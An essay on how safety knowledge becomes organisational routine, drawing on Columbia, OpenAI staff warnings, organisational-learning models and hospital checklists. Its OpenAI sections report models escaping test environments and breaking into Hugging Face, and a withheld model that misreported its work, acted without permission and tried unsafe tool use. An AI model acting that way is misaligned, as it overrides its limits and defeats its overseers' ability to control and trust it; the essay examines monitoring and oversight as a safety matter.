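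The engineers' analysis was also less alarming than it might have been. Over the weekend, a computer model had predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The team discounted this result, partly because the model had overestimated damage in tests with small debris. But the foam was about 400 times larger than anything in those tests, so nobody knew whether the model would overestimate or underestimate the damage.

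On Wednesday morning, Hale phoned a Defense Department representative, and the military started planning. Austin then told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, the senior group in charge of the flight. Ham asked several managers, but not the Debris Assessment Team, whether anyone had a "requirement" for images. The managers knew of none. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. According to notes the board obtained, Ham said that even if the pictures showed something, nobody could do anything about it.

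The Debris Assessment Team took the cancellation as a final refusal of its own request, although the cancellation was partly a response to Hale's. A contractor manager had told the team's other co-chair, Pam Madera, that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". When the board later asked team members what that term meant, most shrugged. The team had to show that the damage was bad before it could get the images it needed to assess that damage.

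That day, Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", and reminding his colleagues of the posters around NASA that told staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads. On Thursday, Barbara Conte of mission operations offered to pursue the images through her own department. Rocha declined because he thought the managers had made up their minds and would want definitive data. Conte and a colleague still raised the matter with a flight director, who checked and then told them by email that he considered it "a dead issue".

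On Friday 24 January, so many engineers came to hear the team's findings that some had to stand in the hallway. The team stressed that it was very unsure where the foam had struck, but concluded that its analysis did not show a danger to the flight. An hour later, manager Don McCormack summarised the briefing for Ham's group without the team's charts. Nobody asked a technical question. Columbia broke apart as it returned to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

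Ham remembers the events differently from the engineers. She said she never received a formal request for satellite images, according to Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003). According to the New York Times (2003), she said she had heard that somebody wanted images and spent much of that Wednesday trying unsuccessfully to find out who. Her account is compatible with much of the board's timeline. She asked managers whether there was a requirement, but the engineers who wanted the images worked under other managers and thought she had already refused. Rocha later said he regretted not speaking up at the management meeting.

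The managers already knew that foam could be dangerous, so a course on the subject would have taught them little. On the Wednesday, Ham asked Austin whether they could say that lost foam would never cause dangerous damage. Austin replied "NO" and listed places where a strike could be catastrophic. The board concluded that managers had asked the right question and admitted the danger, but then failed to follow it up.

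Having safety staff did not solve the problem either. A manager at NASA headquarters called two safety officials on the Wednesday about getting images. One had heard that the strike was within NASA's normal experience. The other, NASA's most senior safety official, left the matter to shuttle management. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) found that safety staff in the shuttle programme frequently accepted critical risks without supporting analysis.

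The board wrote its report knowing the outcome, and warnings look clearer once people know which ones were right. The photographs might also have come too late or shown too little. But the board worked out a rescue and repair plan that might have brought the crew home, so Ham's belief that nothing could be done was at least premature.

### Warnings at OpenAI before the break-in

In 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. The employees told the New York Times, whose report DT Next reprints, that OpenAI added no security measures in response. Months later, OpenAI models escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face.

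This is unusually direct evidence about the fourth link. Staff understood the problem and raised it with people who could act, who replied by putting the release date first. The journalists saw the messages, so the account doesn't depend entirely on the employees' memories. The employees also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that managers dismissed them or acted too slowly.

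OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company was committed to safety and took reports seriously. He pointed to its internal reporting channels and said it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. He acknowledged that OpenAI needed to move faster as its models became more capable.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the measures the employees wanted would have prevented the break-in. The published account doesn't describe them in detail or make clear whether the warnings covered the test that later went wrong. An alert from a monitoring system helps only if somebody can respond before the model does any damage. OpenAI disclosed in September that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, so the measures employees requested in the spring might have failed too. Even so, monitoring might have revealed the escape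 sooner.

It is also unclear how many other warnings the executives had received. Newspapers have little reason to investigate a concern that a manager rejected and that came to nothing. If employees raised 100 concerns and 95 turned out to be harmless, an executive would have had trouble picking out the other five. But monitoring a test is useful even if the test turns out to be safe, so the executives didn't need to predict the break-in to see the value of the request.

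*OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a November 2026 Reuters report reprinted by NDTV, cites five people who said OpenAI staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Employees took these concerns to top leaders and the board. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

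Most of those warnings were about theft. OpenAI kept most of its code in one place, where any employee with access could see details of unrelated projects. In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" about the danger of Chinese infiltration. He shared it with some board members after a hacker took details of GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only messaging channels open to the whole company.

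In a complaint closer to the engineer's problem, three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the *sandboxes*, or closed environments, in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the changes were not always checked for security. OpenAI now says it reviews the tools regularly.

An OpenAI spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company was among the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in protecting itself. She said its recent actions showed its security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". According to one of Reuters' sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026. This was a substantial response, but it came a month after the break-in and years after the first warnings.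 The warnings may still have helped, because people who had thought about the weaknesses for years would have known what to fix.

Outside researchers also found OpenAI unreceptive to bad news at first. In July, the security company Hacktron reported that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, replied that it was "pretty sad" the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. His first reply looks like the defensiveness that Fast and colleagues studied, although he may simply have objected to the researchers' methods. In September, another group's report made little progress in OpenAI's official programme until one of the group contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded quickly. Knowing people at the company got the group a response, which is one reason the professional contacts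 people make on a fellowship could matter more than what they learn.

### The model OpenAI withheld

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its own researchers had raised concerns about the model, so here a lab acted on warnings from its staff even though this disrupted its own plans.

The researchers had measured the problem. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at long tasks and writing, but worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of whether a model does what people want. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe.

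| | Photographs of Columbia | Monitoring of OpenAI's tests | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence staff had** | Unclear film and an uncertain damage model | A gap in monitoring, with no known harm yet | Worse results than the previous model |
| **Last major accident** | Challenger, 17 years earlier | The Hugging Face break-in had not happened | Hugging Face, two months earlier |
| **Likely cost of acting** | Interrupted experiments, possible launch delays | A possible delay to releases | The loss of a planned release |
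| **Response** | Managers cancelled the request | Executives kept to the schedule | OpenAI withheld the model |

Any of these differences could explain why OpenAI responded differently the third time, and three cases are too few to show which ones did. The evidence probably helped, because a manager can dismiss a general worry about monitoring more easily than a test on which the new model did worse than the old one. The burden of proof also seems to have been reversed. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had not reached the standard OpenAI requires, so nobody had to prove that releasing it would cause a disaster.

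Public attention had also made a release riskier for the company. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* describes months of scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident and notes that OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference. OpenAI would have struggled to defend releasing a model with known failings if another incident had followed. That month, Anthropic's executives had also called for AI companies to slow development, and Altman had endorsed the idea. If competitors were likely to slow down too, OpenAI had less to lose by waiting.

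OpenAI also had other models to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and had just added two more models to the range. According to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, a Bulgarian summary of the same Journal report, OpenAI planned to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model, so it didn't have to discard all its work. A model that misreports what it has done is also a worse product, and managers may accept a warning more easily when acting on it serves customers as well as safety.

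The decision is still evidence that researchers' concerns can help stop a release. But the model was finished and OpenAI was about to give it to customers, a stage at which Jain said the company sets an extremely high bar. The engineer's unmonitored test happens earlier, as did the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A lab could be very careful about what it releases and still take too many risks during testing.

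### Safety leaders who resigned

In October 2026, shortly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, David Robinson resigned from its Safety Systems team and published an essay in the Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In three and a half years at the company, he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

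He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He objected in particular to *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that this approach begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. Iterative deployment could also encourage the process Vaughan described, if each fix makes OpenAI's staff more confident that they can fix the next problem.

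Robinson wanted AI companies to use more safety expertise from other fields and to adopt safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power. He also called for new research to ensure that more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching. OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done both the month before, so Robinson's complaint was about how the company worked the rest of the time.

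Robinson's case is discouraging for anyone who hopes to change a lab by placing well-informed people inside it. He had the knowledge and a senior post, and he helped write the rules, but he concluded that the culture was still too dangerous. However, drafting a framework and reporting on launches did not give him the authority to decide whether launches went ahead, so his case is weaker evidence of what someone with that authority could do.

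Jan Leike had said something similar two years earlier. He co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing capacity but reportedly never delivered it. Leike therefore ran short of computing capacity, as the engineer might, even though he co-led a team and OpenAI had made its promise publicly.

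Resignations can put pressure on a company from outside. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024) reports that the departures of Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, prompted other former employees to speak out. The following month, a group of them published an open letter calling for more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

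People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of a lab's safety staff. Employees who persuade their managers have less reason to leave, and while they stay they can say less in public about how they persuaded them. The researchers whose concerns helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra have not written essays about it. Other employees who stay may have lost as many arguments as Robinson but need the salary or hope to win the next one.

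## How one person's knowledge becomes an organisation's routine

Suppose the engineer's manager agrees, and the team postpones its test until a monitor is running. A year later, the engineer has moved to another team and the manager has left the company. The fifth link is whether the team still monitors its tests, which depends on whether monitoring became routine at the lab or was only something those two people had learned to do.

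### How an organisation can know less than its staff

Argyris and Schön (1996) point out in *Organizational Learning II* that an organisation can know less than its members, or more. Social workers may know that labels such as "single parents" miss much of what matters about their clients, while their agency goes on sorting people by those labels. An army's procedures may let it perform very well for a time even if few of its soldiers are outstanding.

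Argyris and Schön count something as organisational learning only if people acting on the organisation's behalf notice that a result is not what they expected, work out why, and change what the organisation does. The change must also become part of members' picture of how the organisation works, or of things like files, work plans and guidelines. If an engineer starts monitoring their own tests and tells nobody, that isn't organisational learning. The same was true when a researcher secretly built the first prototype of the Sidewinder missile at a US Navy research station in the 1950s, until the Navy discovered and adopted the project.

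Schein separated an organisation's stated values from its deeper assumptions. Argyris and Schön make a similar distinction between how members say their organisation acts and the rules an observer would infer by watching them. They add that a gap between the two can be hard to discuss, because pointing it out embarrasses people.

Argyris and Schön's best-known distinction is between single-loop and double-loop learning. In *single-loop learning*, people correct an error but keep their existing goals and standards. For example, an inspector finds a defective product, and engineers change the production method so that later products meet the existing standard. In *double-loop learning*, people also change the goal or standard.

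Switching on the missing monitor is single-loop learning. Adding a checklist item that reminds everyone to switch it on is also single-loop if staff can skip the item whenever it would delay a launch. The learning becomes double-loop when the lab decides it would rather launch late than run an unmonitored test. OpenAI's requirement to monitor its most capable training runs could be either kind. To tell which, outsiders would have to see whether OpenAI still follows the requirement when it would delay a release.

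### Four steps from a hunch to a rule

*An Organizational Learning Framework* (Crossan, Lane and White, 1999) divides the process into four steps, which begin in one person's mind and end in the organisation's procedures.

1. **Intuiting.** Someone senses a pattern or possibility, often before they can put it into words. The engineer feels uneasy about a test that has produced no alerts.
2. **Interpreting.** They explain the idea to themselves and then to others. The engineer realises that nobody would know if the model got out, and tells a colleague.
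3. **Integrating.** A group comes to share the understanding and coordinates what it does. The team agrees to take turns watching its tests.
4. **Institutionalising.** The organisation builds the action into its systems, structures or procedures. The lab changes its software so that no test can start without a monitor.

A course helps mainly with the first two steps. Crossan and colleagues describe an expert's intuition as recognising patterns from past experience, so practice on realistic examples should help the engineer notice a problem, and the right vocabulary makes it easier to explain. The third step requires the team's time and goodwill. Influential people in the organisation generally have to reach some agreement before the fourth step can happen.

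Crossan and colleagues expect formal rules to change rarely and abruptly, even when individuals and groups learn all the time. A team might therefore watch its tests informally for months before anyone revises the rules, and a reorganisation in the meantime could end the practice.

The framework describes learning, and Crossan and colleagues don't claim to have tested it. They illustrate it mainly with the early history of Apple, which they say they do not offer as evidence. When Wiseman (2007) looked at later research in *The Institutionalization of Organizational Learning*, institutionalising, the fourth step, was the one researchers had studied least. They had explored the first three steps but had not fully explained how the fourth happens.

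### Learning by training and learning by hiring

Simon (1989) writes in *Bounded Rationality and Organizational Learning* that an organisation learns only when its members learn or when it takes in new members who know something it didn't. A lab's in-house training uses the first route, and fellowships that supply labs with recruits use the second.

By either route, the knowledge also has to reach whoever needs it. Simon advises asking where in an organisation a piece of knowledge is stored, because it may not be available to the people making the relevant decision. A lab could employ fifty experts on monitoring and still have none on the team about to start a test.

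Hiring works best when schools already teach what the organisation wants. Simon's example is the US Forest Service, which recruited from forestry schools whose graduates had already absorbed its values and even its standard procedures. A university with an unusual approach to teaching, by contrast, has to re-educate every new lecturer, because graduate schools don't train anyone in that approach. AI safety courses could become for labs what forestry schools were for the Forest Service. Until they do, a lab that is stricter than its competitors will have to retrain most of the people it hires from them.

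New members may also take on the organisation's habits instead of changing them. Simon describes an experiment with two groups of five people. One group learns to send all its messages through a leader, while members of the other learn to pass messages to their neighbours in a circle. The experimenters then let members talk to anyone in their own group, and swap people between the groups one at a time until all ten have changed places. Simon predicted that each group would keep its original pattern. He believed somebody had run this experiment but couldn't find where the results were published, so this is better treated as a prediction than as a finding. If he was right, a lab could replace a team's members one by one with safety-trained people and still have a team that works as before.

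### March's model of how people and rules change each other

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, James March (1991) built a mathematical model in which recruits can change an organisation's habits as well as absorb them.

March's model represents the world as 30 yes-or-no facts, each written as 1 or −1. To invent an example, one fact might be whether a certain kind of AI model can escape from a certain kind of test. Each of 50 employees believes 1 or −1 about each fact, or has no opinion (0). The organisation also has a *code*, which stands for the beliefs contained in its procedures, norms and rules. At the start, the code has no opinion on anything and employees' beliefs are random, so on average they know nothing. Nobody can check a belief against the world directly. Two things happen in each period.

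- **Employees conform to the code.** Where the code has an opinion and an employee's belief differs from it, the employee adopts the code's belief with probability *p*₁.
- **The code learns from employees.** Only employees who are right about more facts overall than the code can influence it. If most of these better-informed employees disagree with the code about a fact, the code changes to their belief with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₂)ᵏ.

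Here *p*₂ measures how readily the code learns, and *k* is the number of better-informed employees who disagree with the code about the fact minus the number who agree. The formula treats each extra dissenter as another attempt to change the code, with probability *p*₂ of success. The code stays the same only if every attempt fails, which has probability (1 − *p*₂)ᵏ.

If *p*₂ is 0.1, the chances in one period are as follows.

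| Better-informed staff who disagree with the code | Better-informed staff who agree with it | *k* | Chance that the code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 41% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The last row is discouraging for an engineer who is the only person to have taken a course, because one equally well-informed colleague who is content with current practice cancels out the engineer's influence.

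Even without such a colleague, the engineer may conform before the code changes. Suppose *p*₁ is 0.5, so the engineer has an even chance of conforming in each period, and the code gets the first chance to change. The probability that neither happens in a given period is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, in which case the same probabilities apply in the next period. The probability that the code changes before the engineer conforms is therefore 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.45), or about 18%. If the engineer gets the first chance to conform in each period, this probability falls to about 9%.

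If the engineer conformed half as readily, the 18% would rise to about 31%, almost as high as the 33% that would result from doubling the lab's readiness to learn. Helping people hold on to what they learned for longer may therefore matter about as much as giving them better knowledge and arguments, which is what courses usually try to do. Regular contact with former classmates might help, as might keeping friends outside the company, which 80,000 Hours suggests.

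### Why slow conformity and some turnover can help

March ran 80 simulations for each combination of settings. When membership and the facts stayed fixed, employees and the code always ended up with the same beliefs, some true and some false. Learning then stopped, because the code changes only in response to people whose beliefs differ from those in it.

When employees conformed faster, they agreed sooner, but their shared beliefs were less accurate on average. Results were by far the best when employees conformed slowly and the code learned quickly. A lab that rapidly teaches recruits how it does things makes them useful sooner, but it may also lose knowledge that only they had.

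In March's model, an organisation with a mixture of fast and slow conformers did better than one where everyone conformed at the mixture's average rate. The slow conformers contributed most of the improvement, but until everyone agreed, the fast conformers got most of the benefit because they quickly adopted what others had contributed to the organisation's code. March concluded that nobody has an obvious personal reason to be a slow conformer. An engineer who keeps objecting to unmonitored tests similarly has no obvious personal reason to do so, even if the lab benefits.

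March then let some employees leave in each period and replaced them with newcomers who had random beliefs. When people conformed slowly, turnover made the code less accurate after 20 periods. When they conformed quickly, with *p*₁ at 0.9, moderate turnover made it more accurate. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but more of what they knew was missing from the code.

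Turnover mattered even more when the facts could change. March gave each fact a 2% chance of reversing in each period. Without turnover, the code became more accurate for a while, then lost accuracy until it was no better than guessing, because everyone had come to agree and nobody noticed that the facts had changed. Giving each employee a 10% chance of being replaced each period prevented this. Beliefs about what an AI model can do also go out of date quickly, and OpenAI had underestimated its model before the Hugging Face break-in.

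Simon is more pessimistic about turnover than March because he assumes a different kind of recruit. March's recruits have random beliefs, so some are right where the organisation is wrong, whereas Simon's bring the common beliefs of the outside world into an organisation that is trying to be different. Turnover could therefore help a lab that is behind the rest of its field on safety, while a lab that is ahead has more to lose. March also warns that recruits do less to improve the code if they already think like the organisation, which could apply to former fellows whom a lab's own staff selected and mentored.

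Nobody seems to have measured *p*₁ or *p*₂ in an AI lab, so the percentages are useful only for comparing one situation with another. The model also leaves out much of what stopped people in the earlier cases. It assumes that all employees have the same rank and that the code can identify those whose beliefs are more accurate than its own. NASA's managers couldn't tell who knew more than they did when engineers asked for photographs of Columbia's wing. Since beliefs in the model are only about facts, it also can't represent a manager who accepts that a test is dangerous and runs it anyway to meet a deadline.

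### Five trainees in one team or in five

Suppose a lab can send five engineers on a safety course and has to choose between one from each of five teams and all five from the same team. March's model has a single code for the whole organisation, but the same arithmetic can apply to each team if teams have their own habits. The table keeps *p*₁ at 0.5 and *p*₂ at 0.1, gives the code the first chance to change in each period, and assumes that trainees who adopt the code's belief about monitoring still have more correct beliefs overall than the code contains.

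| | Nobody well-informed defends the team's current practice | One well-informed colleague in each team defends it |
|---|---|---|
| **One trainee in each of five teams** | 18% chance of change in each team | No chance |
| **Five trainees in one team** | 47% chance of change in that team | 37% chance |

If nobody defends the old practice, spreading five trainees across different teams works better than putting them all in one. Spreading them out changes about 0.9 teams on average, compared with fewer than 0.5 when they work together, because a fifth trainee in the same team adds less than the first. But if each team has one knowledgeable person who prefers the old practice, trainees who are spread out change nothing, while five in the same team still have a reasonable chance of changing it.

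The better choice therefore depends on what the trainees will ask for. Few experts would defend leaving a monitor off because somebody forgot to switch it on, so one trained person in each team may be enough to fix that. An engineer who wants to delay a launch is likely to need allies on the same team, because many people would defend the launch date.

### How large a minority has to be

Training a whole team at once is expensive, so it would be useful to know how few people are enough to change the team's routine. In the best-known experiment on this question, Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30 (*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, 2018).

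In each round, the experimenters paired people at random and showed them a picture of a face. Each person typed a name for it without seeing the other's choice. Both earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Participants didn't know whom they were playing with or how large the group was, yet every group soon settled on a single name.

The researchers' confederates then began using a different name and never switched back. In the five groups where they made up 15% to 21% of the group, a few of the other participants adopted the new name, but most of those switched back, and by the last round an average of only 6% of the other participants were using it. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 35%, between 72% and 100% of the other participants were using the new name by the end. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference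 between failure and success.

This is good evidence that a small increase in the size of a committed minority can have a sudden, large effect. A lab that trains a few people, sees no change and gives up may have stopped just short of the number it needed. But Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a general law. Their model predicts a threshold of about 24% for people who choose a name by looking back at their last 12 interactions. In simulations in the supplementary materials, it is about 40% for people who look back at their last 100. It falls below 10% if people like the new option twice as much as the old one. An engineer who makes monitoring quick and easy may therefore need fewer allies than one who offers better arguments for it.

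Labs also differ from the experiment in ways that changing a number in the model can't capture. All participants had equal power, so nobody could order the group to use one name or forbid another. In a lab, one executive can make monitoring compulsory without any support from staff, or cancel it when three quarters of them want it. The participants' only aim was to match a partner, and neither name was better than the other. In a lab, an engineer can monitor a test even if nobody else does, but monitoring uses time and computing capacity that others may want.

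The experiment is therefore most relevant to habits that colleagues settle among themselves, such as whether people check one another's tests. A quarter of an eight-person team is only two people, but a quarter of a 4,000-person company is 1,000, far more than most courses could train. The confederates in the experiment never wavered, but real trainees do. If only half of those who take a course keep up what they learned, a team has to train half its members to end up with a committed quarter.

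### What leaves when people leave

Trainees who change a team's habits may still take the improvement with them when they leave. Argyris and Schön say this happens often in software companies and research firms, where people move frequently and a new practice may be known only to those who introduced it. They mention organisations that were crippled when the one person who really understood the budget left. At an AI lab, that person might be the only one who knows which of a monitor's alerts to take seriously.

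In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet found that ambulance companies lost twice as much experience through staff leaving as through the remaining staff's skills fading. This suggests that refresher courses for people who stay at a lab may address the smaller part of the problem, although an ambulance crew's skills are very different from an AI engineer's.

Deliberate improvements can fade as well. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* analysed 2,732 quality-improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer and found that loss of knowledge affected the gains.

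A new employee can follow a procedure without having met the person who wrote it, and prescribed procedures seem to limit the damage from turnover. *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* used four years of data from the US stores of a large retail chain. Stores with more turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service on average, but the effect was weaker where managers kept closely to set standards. Stores that follow standards may simply have better managers, so the standards may not explain the whole difference.

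More turnover isn't always worse, however. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019) found that in 30 divisions of one agency, performance on tasks with many prescribed rules was highest at a moderate level of turnover. This is consistent with March's idea that an organisation whose members all follow the code needs some newcomers. *When Does Employee Turnover Matter?* notes that research on overall turnover and performance has had inconsistent results, and argues that it matters who leaves, from which positions and how good their replacements are. Losing the only engineer who can run a lab's monitoring, for example, could harm it more than losing 50 others.

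To make the practice last after the current staff leave, the engineer can try to get it written into something the team uses for every test. A note in a shared document is easy to add but also easy to ignore. A checklist reminds staff before each test, though a busy person can tick a box without looking. Software that won't start a test until a monitor is running works even if everybody has forgotten the course. An approval step, in which a named person must confirm that somebody will receive the alerts, adds human judgement but can become a formality. The engineer will usually need permission to add software or approval steps because they affect other teams.

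A written rule can also stay in use long after it has stopped working. Argyris and Schön use March's term *competence trap* for cases where success leads an organisation to keep doing something after conditions have changed. A monitor designed for this year's model may miss what next year's can do. A team that knows only the rule will keep using the monitor without seeing a problem, so somebody has to remember what it was meant to catch.

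When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, the company kept the framework he had helped to draft but presumably lost what he knew about the reasons for its rules, except for what he had written down or told colleagues. A lab can keep more of this knowledge by recording, beside each rule, the reason for it, the incident that prompted it and the conditions under which someone should reconsider it. Later staff can then tell when a new model has made a rule obsolete.

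## Training alone compared with organisational change in hospitals, industry and other workplaces

Few studies measure how a training course affects outcomes across a whole organisation, such as how many of a hospital's patients die. Most of those that do looked at training combined with another change, such as a compulsory meeting before each operation. It is therefore hard to tell what the training contributed, but the studies are still useful to an AI lab deciding whether to pay for more courses or change how it runs its tests.

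### Team training in veterans' hospitals

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans, began training surgical teams nationwide in 2006. Each hospital spent two months preparing, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could take the course together. They learned to challenge one another about safety risks, recognise warning signs and step back to reassess a situation.

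Trained hospitals also had to hold briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards, using a checklist that each hospital adapted. For the next year, trainers phoned every quarter to coach the staff and ask how many operations had included a briefing.

*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 trained hospitals with 34 that had not yet had the training, using data on 182,409 operations. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others, though the 7% fall could easily have been chance. Trained hospitals had about 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations for each extra quarter they had been in the programme.

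Regional directors at the VHA ranked possible training dates by how ready their hospitals were, so the order was not random and the keenest hospitals may have gone first. The trained hospitals also started with a higher death rate, 17 per 1,000 operations compared with 15, and both groups finished at 14. Hospitals that have had an unusually bad year tend to improve the next year whatever they do. When Neily and colleagues compared hospitals with similar starting points, the trained hospitals improved about one and a half times as much as the others, instead of two and a half times.

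Staff said the briefings had helped some teams discover, just before an operation, that the patient was taking a blood thinner or that they needed an implant or piece of equipment that wasn't in the room. Two thirds of the trained hospitals also said that their operating rooms had become more efficient. If they are right, a safety routine can save time as well as use it, and an engineer asking for a short briefing before each test could reasonably make that point to a busy manager.

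Neily and colleagues suspect that the briefings were a key component. Deaths fell more in hospitals that reported holding more of them, though nobody audited those reports. The study can't show the effect of the course alone, because every trained hospital received the whole programme.

### A checklist that worked in a trial but not across a province

The year before, *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) had reported an even larger improvement from a simpler programme. Eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a 19-item World Health Organization checklist. The surgical team stopped three times during each operation to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity and whether anyone had given antibiotics. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11% to 7%.

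The study had no comparison group, and the improvements at individual hospitals may have more than one explanation. At one hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. At another, 94% of patients were already getting all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked. That share didn't change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings may have helped there, or staff may have been more careful because they knew they were being studied.

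Governments and hospitals adopted the checklist quickly. From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covered more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, before and after each hospital introduced its checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

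Nearly all the large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, covers an editorial that Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote to accompany the study. A nurse can record a checklist as complete even if half the team wasn't listening. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory but staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations. Deaths fell only among patients with complete checklists, but staff probably found it hardest to finish the list for the patients in most danger, which may explain part of the difference.

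Ontario required no formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme or special effort when they introduced the checklist. A lack of training therefore does not fully explain why Ontario's rule failed. Unlike the VHA, the province did not require a year of coaching.

The Ontario result also does not rule out a benefit, because its margin of error runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. That range excludes anything like the halving of deaths in the first trial, but just includes a reduction close to the VHA's 18%. Some of the people who had introduced the checklist in Canada, including two who worked on the first trial in Toronto, objected to the study's method and conclusions in a commentary published by Longwoods.

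South Carolina later tried a voluntary surgical checklist programme. According to PSNet's *Mortality trends after voluntary checklist based surgical safety collaborative*, participating hospitals went through a multi-part process to support the checklist and change their culture. Mathias (2017) reports that deaths fell in the 14 hospitals that took part and rose slightly in the state's other 44. Part of this difference could be due to which hospitals signed up, since those that volunteer may be better at improving in general.

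| Programme | What hospitals had to do | Support | Deaths in participating hospitals | Deaths in comparison hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VHA | Hold briefings and debriefings | Day-long team course and a year of coaching | 1.7% to 1.4% | 1.5% to 1.4% |
| First checklist trial | Use the checklist | A local leader, plus lectures, written materials or guidance | 1.5% to 0.8% | None |
| Ontario | Publish how often they used a checklist | Mostly each hospital's own programme | 0.71% to 0.65% | None |
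| South Carolina | Nothing, as the programme was voluntary | Shared education and help with implementation | 3.38% to 2.84% | 3.50% to 3.71% |

The death rates differ so much between rows because the studies covered different kinds of operation, so only the changes are worth comparing.

Ontario's experience is a warning for labs that plan to rely on a written rule. A lab could require monitoring and report that 100% of its tests complied even if nobody was reading the alerts. The count could also be unreliable if the person who made it had a launch date to meet.

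### Crew resource management in aviation

The VHA adapted its course from *crew resource management*, which airlines use to teach crews to work together. That training grew out of accidents in which the aircraft could have landed safely. In December 1978, a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, while dealing with a landing-gear problem. The other crew members mentioned the fuel but didn't get him to act. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. NASA held a workshop on crew teamwork the following year, and United started one of the first full training programmes in 1981.

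Captains learn to brief the crew, ask for information and invite disagreement. Junior crew learn to state a concern specifically and repeat it if nobody responds. Crews also learn to divide the work so somebody keeps flying the aircraft while others deal with a fault. They practise together in a simulator and then go over what they did.

There is decent evidence that this training changes behaviour. *Team Training in the Skies* (2001), by Eduardo Salas and colleagues, reviewed 58 published evaluations. Participants generally liked the training and learned from it, and many behaved differently in a simulator or in flight, but the reviewers couldn't say whether it had made flying safer. A 2008 meta-analysis by Paul O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 studies and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour, but it also had too little evidence to judge the effect on accidents.

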